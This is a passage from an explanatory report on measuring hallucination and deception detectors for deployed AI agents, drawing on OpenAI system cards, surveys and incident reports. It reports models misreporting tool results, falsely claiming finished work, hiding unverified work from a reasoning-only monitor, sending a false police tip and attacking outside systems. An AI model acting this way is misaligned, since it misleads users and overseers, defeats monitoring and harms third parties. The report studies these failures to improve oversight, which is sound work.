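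The operator should repeat the measurements after each change to the model, its prompt or a tool. When Naagarajan and Streif made their airline agent's output more random, their monitor's AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793. A new reference set of successful runs raised it to 0.814. Changing the model could have a much larger effect. If the detector uses a model hosted by another company, the operator should also rerun a fixed set of labelled cases on a schedule, since the model's behavior can change without notice.

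### Ranking runs or stopping them

A flag with a precision of 6% can still be useful for review. If 1% of runs are bad, a person reading random runs has to read about 100 to find a failure, but only about 18 if they read flagged runs. A false alarm then takes a few minutes of someone's time, but reviewing all 14,585 of the shop's flags at two minutes each would take 486 hours. A detector that ranks runs by score would help, because staff could start at the top and read as many as they have time for. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using their monitor this way. They also advise keeping a record of every alert, so that nobody can quietly discard failed runs.

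Stopping a run takes stronger evidence, because a false alarm affects the customer. Suppose a bad run that continues costs $C_m$ and wrongly stopping a sound run costs $C_s$. If stopping prevents the whole loss, it is worthwhile on average when

$$\frac{C_m}{C_s} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

At a precision of 60%, acting on a flag is worthwhile if a bad run does at least 0.7 times as much harm as a false alarm. The bad run has to do about 3 times as much harm at 24% precision, and about 17 times as much at 6%. Sending a large refund to the wrong person could easily do 17 times as much harm as making a customer wait for approval, but giving a slightly wrong delivery date probably wouldn't.

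How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens after the stop. Sadhuka and colleagues ended the runs they flagged. On a set of math problems, the model generated 16% less text, but the share of problems answered correctly fell from 57% to 49% because false alarms ended about one in seven of the runs that would have been correct. Pausing flagged runs until a person has checked them would avoid most of that loss, but it takes staff time.

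The machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) used an automated checker to find hallucinated references in submissions. The organizers say the checker had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it would flag a real paper if the citation gave its title in English translation. At least three people reviewed each flagged submission, and the conference rejected only those with confirmed hallucinations.

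Narrow checks are better suited to stopping runs automatically. If 1% of runs are bad, and a check catches 30% of those but flags 0.1% of sound runs, 75% of its flags are right. A rule that blocks refunds without an eligibility result could be at least that precise, provided the record is complete. A broad LLM judge can rank the remaining runs for review.

An operator can also run a narrow check first and use the judge less often. Kim and colleagues ran a rule-based citation checker and sent only the references it couldn't settle to Claude Sonnet 4.6. This combined system caught 99.0% of the fake references and flagged 3.7% of the real ones. When Sonnet judged every reference with the same checker available as a tool, it flagged 43.1% of the real ones. The researchers had developed the checker alongside the benchmark, so these results are probably close to the best case. Even so, if 2% of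 references were fake, only about 35% of the combined system's flags would be right.

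## What has been measured in deployed systems?

Most of the published figures from live systems come from OpenAI, which measured how often its own models misled users. In ordinary use, the models misreported tool results and falsely claimed to have finished tasks, each in well under 1% of responses. These figures don't measure how accurate a hallucination detector is on live agent runs. The other evidence is mainly incident reports, surveys and product announcements, which are even weaker evidence of detector accuracy.

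### False reports in ChatGPT conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analyzed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They work at OpenAI, and their main aim was to forecast how a new model would behave after release. To check the forecasts, they had to measure what happened in live use. A GPT-5 model read the last response in each conversation, along with the reasoning behind it, and looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Six of these are close to hallucination. The table gives their rates per 100,000 responses:

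| What the model did | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Presented something as true although its reasoning indicated otherwise | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Claimed to have completed a task or answered a question when it hadn't | 256.0 | 259.1 |
| Presented uncertain or incomplete information as certain or complete | 244.0 | 246.8 |
| Misstated a tool's output or invented a tool result | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Used the browser as a calculator but behaved as if it had run a search | 11.0 | 35.2 |
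| Said it was working in the background when it wasn't | 16.0 | 8.3 |

GPT-5.4 misreported its tool use in about one response in 480, three times as often as GPT-5.2. The samples, about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and 200,000 from GPT-5.2, are large enough to rule out chance. Changes in what users asked for don't explain the increase either. When the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer conversations from the GPT-5.2 period, the rate was about one in 505, almost the same as in live use. The cause is therefore probably the model or the tools and settings it ran with. A company can't assume that a newer model will report its tool use more accurately.

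The rates also changed while a model was in use. In the older deployments, the typical variation during one model's use was larger than the typical difference between successive models. OpenAI was changing its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives) and other settings during these periods, so the model may not have caused the variation.

The 0.2% rate isn't a reliable guide to how often a shop's own refund agent would misreport tools. The data leave out ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding agent Codex, conversations with file attachments, and all traffic through OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build agents on its models. The rate is also a share of all responses, including those that had nothing to do with tools. If only a tenth of the responses involved a tool, the rate among those would be about 2%.

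The categories are also narrower than hallucination. The first row of the table counts a false statement only if the model's reasoning showed that it wasn't true, so it leaves out unintentional mistakes. An agent that repeated the $48 from the faulty database wouldn't appear in any row, because it reported the tool's output accurately and its reasoning showed no doubt about it. These figures therefore provide almost no information about silent faults.

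Williams and colleagues reused graders that OpenAI had validated for earlier system cards, but they don't report the graders' error rates on this traffic. The grader flagged 0.207% of GPT-5.4's responses for misreporting tools, so its false positive rate can't be more than about 0.207%. That is far below the judge's 13.9% in the base-rate example. But real cases are so rare here that a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about half of the flags wrong. The flag rate doesn't limit how many cases the grader could have missed.

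OpenAI acknowledges in its GPT-5.6 system card that the judge for fabricated facts, the first row of the table, has lower precision than the others. In the GPT-5.5 card, it suggests that removing personal details from conversations may cause false positives in this category, perhaps because a correct statement can look invented without the details that support it.

OpenAI has an interest in reporting low rates, since customers choose between its models and those of its competitors. It still published a threefold rise in misreported tool use. It also disclosed that the browser-as-calculator behavior appeared in 35.2 responses per 100,000, about 21 times the 1.7 it had forecast. Publishing these unfavorable results makes its figures more credible, but nobody outside the company has checked them.

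### How accurate was the deception monitor?

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) describes a monitor that read the models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of live traffic. The monitor flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% of those from gpt-5-thinking as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions. On a separate internal set of deceptive and honest conversations, the monitor had 81% precision and 84% recall.

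If both figures held on live traffic, the true rate of deception for gpt-5-thinking would be

$$\frac{0.021 \times 0.81}{0.84} \approx 2.0\%$$

which is almost the same as the flagged rate, because the false alarms and the missed cases nearly cancel out. But precision depends on how common deception is in the set, and the card doesn't give that share. For 81% of the live flags to be right, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about 0.4% of honest responses. If it wrongly flagged 1%, only about half of its flags would be right.

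The six rates for GPT-5.4 in the table add up to 1.1%, but the total share of responses affected is lower if some fall into more than one category. The sum is below the 2.1% for gpt-5-thinking, but OpenAI changed both the categories and the graders between the two measurements, so the difference isn't evidence of improvement.

In OpenAI's separate count of factual errors in ChatGPT traffic with web browsing, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses and 22.0% of o3's contained at least one major false claim. For gpt-5-thinking, that is more than twice the share of responses flagged for deception. A monitor that looks for signs of dishonesty in a model's reasoning will miss many false answers because the reasoning behind them contains no such signs.

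Deliberate tests produce much higher rates of deceptive responses than ordinary traffic. When OpenAI disabled the browsing tool or made it return errors, gpt-5-thinking responded deceptively 11% of the time and o3 61%. A company that used the test rate to plan its staffing would expect far too many failures.

### Monitoring coding agents inside OpenAI

OpenAI also monitors the coding agents its employees use. According to IT Brief UK, it monitored tens of millions of their runs in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them in deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest level. OpenAI reports that the monitor flagged every case employees had reported separately, and some they hadn't.

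That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems because employees can report only the failures they notice, and those are probably the easiest for a monitor to find too. Employees and the monitor could both miss a wrong figure that looks plausible.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reports tests of an improved version of such a monitor on transcripts that people had labelled. The monitor grades behavior from 0 to 4, and human reviewers mainly read runs graded 3 or 4. On 21 real internal transcripts labelled as severity 3, it gave a grade of 3 or 4 in 97.6% of attempts. On 63 borderline cases, it did so in 69% of attempts. If OpenAI found these transcripts with an earlier monitor or through employees' reports, the measured recall is probably too high, because the set leaves out failures that nobody noticed. The card doesn't report this monitor's precision.

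To estimate how well the monitor would find kinds of misbehavior that its prompt doesn't describe, OpenAI also removed each category from the prompt in turn and reran the monitor. It still gave 95% of the severity-3 cases a grade of at least 2, but it gave fewer than half of them a 3. Most new kinds of failure would therefore be recorded, but many would not reach a person under the review process at the time. OpenAI says it is developing further stages that show reviewers unusual cases with lower grades.

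The GPT-5.6 card gives overclaiming success as an example of low-severity misbehavior, while severity 3 covers actions such as deleting someone's cloud data without asking. A monitor built on this scale could work as intended and still flag few false reports of success for review.

In one of the more serious false reports from OpenAI's internal traffic, GPT-5.6 Sol changed a research draft to state that an equation had been computed and verified. When the user challenged this, the model found that the script had assigned the expected answer rather than getting it from the integral. A check that compared the draft with the script's output would have passed the number, because the output contained it, so detecting the false claim required reading the code to see where the number came from.

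In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI also examined why a monitor that reads only a model's reasoning missed cases in tests with unreliable tools. In the missed cases, GPT-5.6 Sol detected that its tools weren't working, but its reasoning often described the failure as temporary or included a plan to disclose it. Only the final response presented unverified work as finished. Its predecessor, GPT-5.5, more often stated in its reasoning that it would answer as though the changes had been made, so the same monitor caught it more easily. A monitor should read both the reasoning and the final response, and the operator should retest it whenever the model changes.

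This also complicates comparisons between models, because a drop in flags shows a drop in failures only if the monitor catches the same share of failures in both models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports about half as many high-severity flags as for GPT-5.6 Sol when both models handled simulated versions of employees' coding work. Astra also did better in several direct tests, so much of the improvement is probably real.

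### A false tip that took two months to discover

Incident reports can't give a failure rate, but they can show how long a failure may go unnoticed. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes part of the form: "I may have information regarding this case."

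An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, and the company took more than two months to find out, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). The police announced the incident on October 9, 83 days after the model sent the tip, which apparently didn't divert any police resources. Anthropic's report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes this and other unintended actions on real websites and calls their impact minimal. Anthropic has an interest in that assessment, but the police independently confirmed that its model sent the tip.

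The tip was partly a hallucination. The model had been given random webpages and had no information about a murder, so its evidence didn't support the tip. But its task was to make up examples, and it may have written the tip as sample text for a form. The more serious failure was sending the tip to a real police department, which Anthropic hadn't intended.

A check on the model's final answer would have come too late, because the model had already sent the false statement through a tool call. A gate that held every form submission to an outside website for approval would have stopped it without having to check whether the tip was true.

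The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes another set of incidents, in which the models had received false information. In security tests, Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and the models attacked outside systems. The models' assumption that they were in a simulation could be a hallucination under Shan and colleagues' definition, because they acted on something false. It wasn't one under Badave and colleagues' definition, because the prompt supported it, so no check against the prompt could have found the error.

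The search shows that a company can examine its past runs on a very large scale. But the company was looking for unauthorized internet access, which leaves a more distinctive trace than a wrong number in an ordinary answer.

### What companies say about their own checks

Surveys show what people say they do, which is weaker evidence than a count of failures. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed survey of agents in use. It draws on interviews with 20 teams and survey responses from 306 practitioners, collected between April and November 2025. Its main results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or on trial with users.

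Teams relied mainly on people to evaluate 74% of the deployed agents, with LLM judges and other methods in a supporting role. Three-quarters of the teams used no formal benchmarks and relied instead on expert feedback or on comparing versions with real users. About two-thirds of the agents (68%) ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Human review gives some protection against hallucinations, but how much depends on what the reviewer can see. A clinician may recognize a wrong diagnosis in a draft, but someone who sees only "total revenue: $32,000" has no reason to suspect that the total left out some rows.

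An LLM judge that takes a few seconds would be fast enough for most of the deployed agents Pan and colleagues studied. Two-thirds of the agents could take minutes or longer to respond, and only 5 of the 20 interviewed teams needed answers in real time. These results weaken the common objection that LLM judges are too slow, although a voice agent would need a faster check.

The sample isn't representative, because Pan and colleagues found many participants through their professional networks and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They advise against treating the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. Agents have also improved a lot since 2025, so teams may now let them run longer without a person stepping in.

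*AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a newer and larger survey by Splunk, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. Of the 2,050 IT and engineering professionals surveyed in ten countries, 62% frequently used agents to work out why a system had failed, while 56% had no way to measure the quality of the agents' output.

The respondents were more confident about hallucinations. Seeing when a model invents an answer was important to 85% of them, and 58% said they could reliably catch it. If the same people also answered the question about measuring output quality, at least 14% claimed to catch hallucinations reliably while having no way to measure that quality. The 58% is better read as a measure of confidence, because someone who has never counted the missed cases can't know that a check is reliable.

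About half of Splunk's respondents said their monitoring tools weren't designed for AI, and 38% said their organization hadn't decided who was responsible for a misbehaving agent. Splunk benefits if companies conclude that they need better monitoring tools, so its figures on unmet needs should be read with some caution. Still, its finding that many teams don't measure quality fits the results of Pan and colleagues, who have less to gain.

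### What a product launch can show

Companies can now buy hallucination checks for agents as a standard feature. Agile Brand Guide's *Twilio Adds Hallucination Detection and Task Completion Scoring for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the communications company Twilio released two tools in public beta on November 17, 2026. One looks for hallucinations, and the other scores whether the agent completed its task. Both are part of Conversation Intelligence, Twilio's service for analyzing conversations with customers.

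The launch shows demand for these checks, but it isn't evidence that they work. A buyer would need to know whether the hallucination tool receives the tool results or only the conversation. If it receives only the conversation, it can't tell an $84 refund from a $94 one unless the customer mentions the price. A completion score based on the conversation alone would have the same problem.

As with the answer checkers described earlier, a vendor's own accuracy figures would be a poor substitute for testing on a few hundred of the buyer's runs and checking the outcomes against the buyer's databases.

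### The missing figures

None of these measurements gives both the precision and the recall of a hallucination detector on an unselected sample of live agent runs. OpenAI's figures of 81% and 84% come from an internal test set, and its 97.6% recall comes from 21 selected transcripts. Anthropic came closer when it tested the gate in Claude Code on real tool calls, but that gate checks for unauthorized actions, not hallucinations.

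If OpenAI's grader missed as many misreported tools in GPT-5.4's responses as it found, roughly estimating its recall would take some 7,000 reviews, about as many as in the shop example. That is only 1% of the GPT-5.4 sample, so a company of OpenAI's size has enough data. The obstacles may be privacy, since people would have to read users' conversations, and the cost of expert labels. Each review of a long agent run would also take much more work, because the reviewer would have to check the tool results against the original systems to find silent faults.
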